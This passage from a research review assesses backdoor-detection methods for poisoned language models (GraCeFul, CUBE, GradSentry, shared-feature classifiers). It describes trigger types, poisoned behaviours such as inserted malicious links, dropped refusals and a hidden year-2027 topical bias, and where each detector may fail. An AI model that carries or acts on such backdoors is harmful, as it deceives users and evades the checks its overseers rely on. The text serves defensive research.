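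On Llama-2-7B, GraCeFul detected 98–100% of the poisoned examples in three question-answering datasets and 87–89% in a fourth, while discarding almost no clean examples. The three attacks tested used rare words, an inserted sentence and a pair of ordinary words as triggers. Wu and colleagues say the method could in theory handle any kind of backdoor, but they didn't test a syntactic or style trigger.

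For each token of the answer, the gradient of the output weights is (p − y)hᵀ, where p is the model's probability for each possible token, y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, and h is the hidden vector. The gradient therefore depends heavily on the words in the answer. In these tests, every poisoned answer ended with the same sentence about clicking a link, while normal answers were only about five tokens long. The poisoned examples might well cluster because of that sentence, whatever the trigger was.

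If so, GraCeFul should also catch style triggers that produce a fixed sentence, but could struggle when the attacker wants varied harmful answers. One could test this by adding the fixed sentence to some answers without putting a trigger in their questions. GradSentry's tests include biblical style, but the target is a malicious link, so GradSentry too may be detecting the output rather than the trigger.

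Wu and colleagues ran CUBE on the same data. It found all the poisoned examples but also discarded about 10% to 66% of the clean ones, which fits the expectation that clustering is harder without labels. In their plots of hidden states, the clean examples split into separate groups. CUBE's perfect detection of the inserted sentence is surprising, since CUBE had almost no effect on that kind of trigger in You and Lowd's film reviews. The fixed output may have helped here too.

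### Features shared between backdoors

A defender who screens prompts needs a detector that works on triggers it wasn't trained on. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, and kept the sparse features that differed most between the two. This controls for how unusual the prompt itself is, which most of the style and syntax experiments don't do. They then trained a classifier on the features from one backdoor and applied it to others without retraining.

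Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the classifier's average AUROC ranged from 60% to 81%. The best single feature reached 70% to 87%. These scores are above chance, but at the low false-alarm rates that screening requires, a detector with these scores would probably miss most triggered prompts. The triggers were again inserted words, phrases and lines of context.

The word "syntactic" can be misleading in this literature. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it for attacks that insert trigger tokens, as opposed to "semantic" triggers, which depend on a prompt's topic. A good detection result for "syntactic" triggers in a large model may therefore have nothing to do with sentence structure.

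Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model to associate the year 2027 with content about Israel, and the association spread to unrelated questions. Features specific to Hebrew text and Israeli topics controlled this backdoor, but the shared features did not respond strongly to it or reliably suppress it. A style trigger that makes a model drop its refusals might use the shared features, while one that only biases its answers towards a subject might not.
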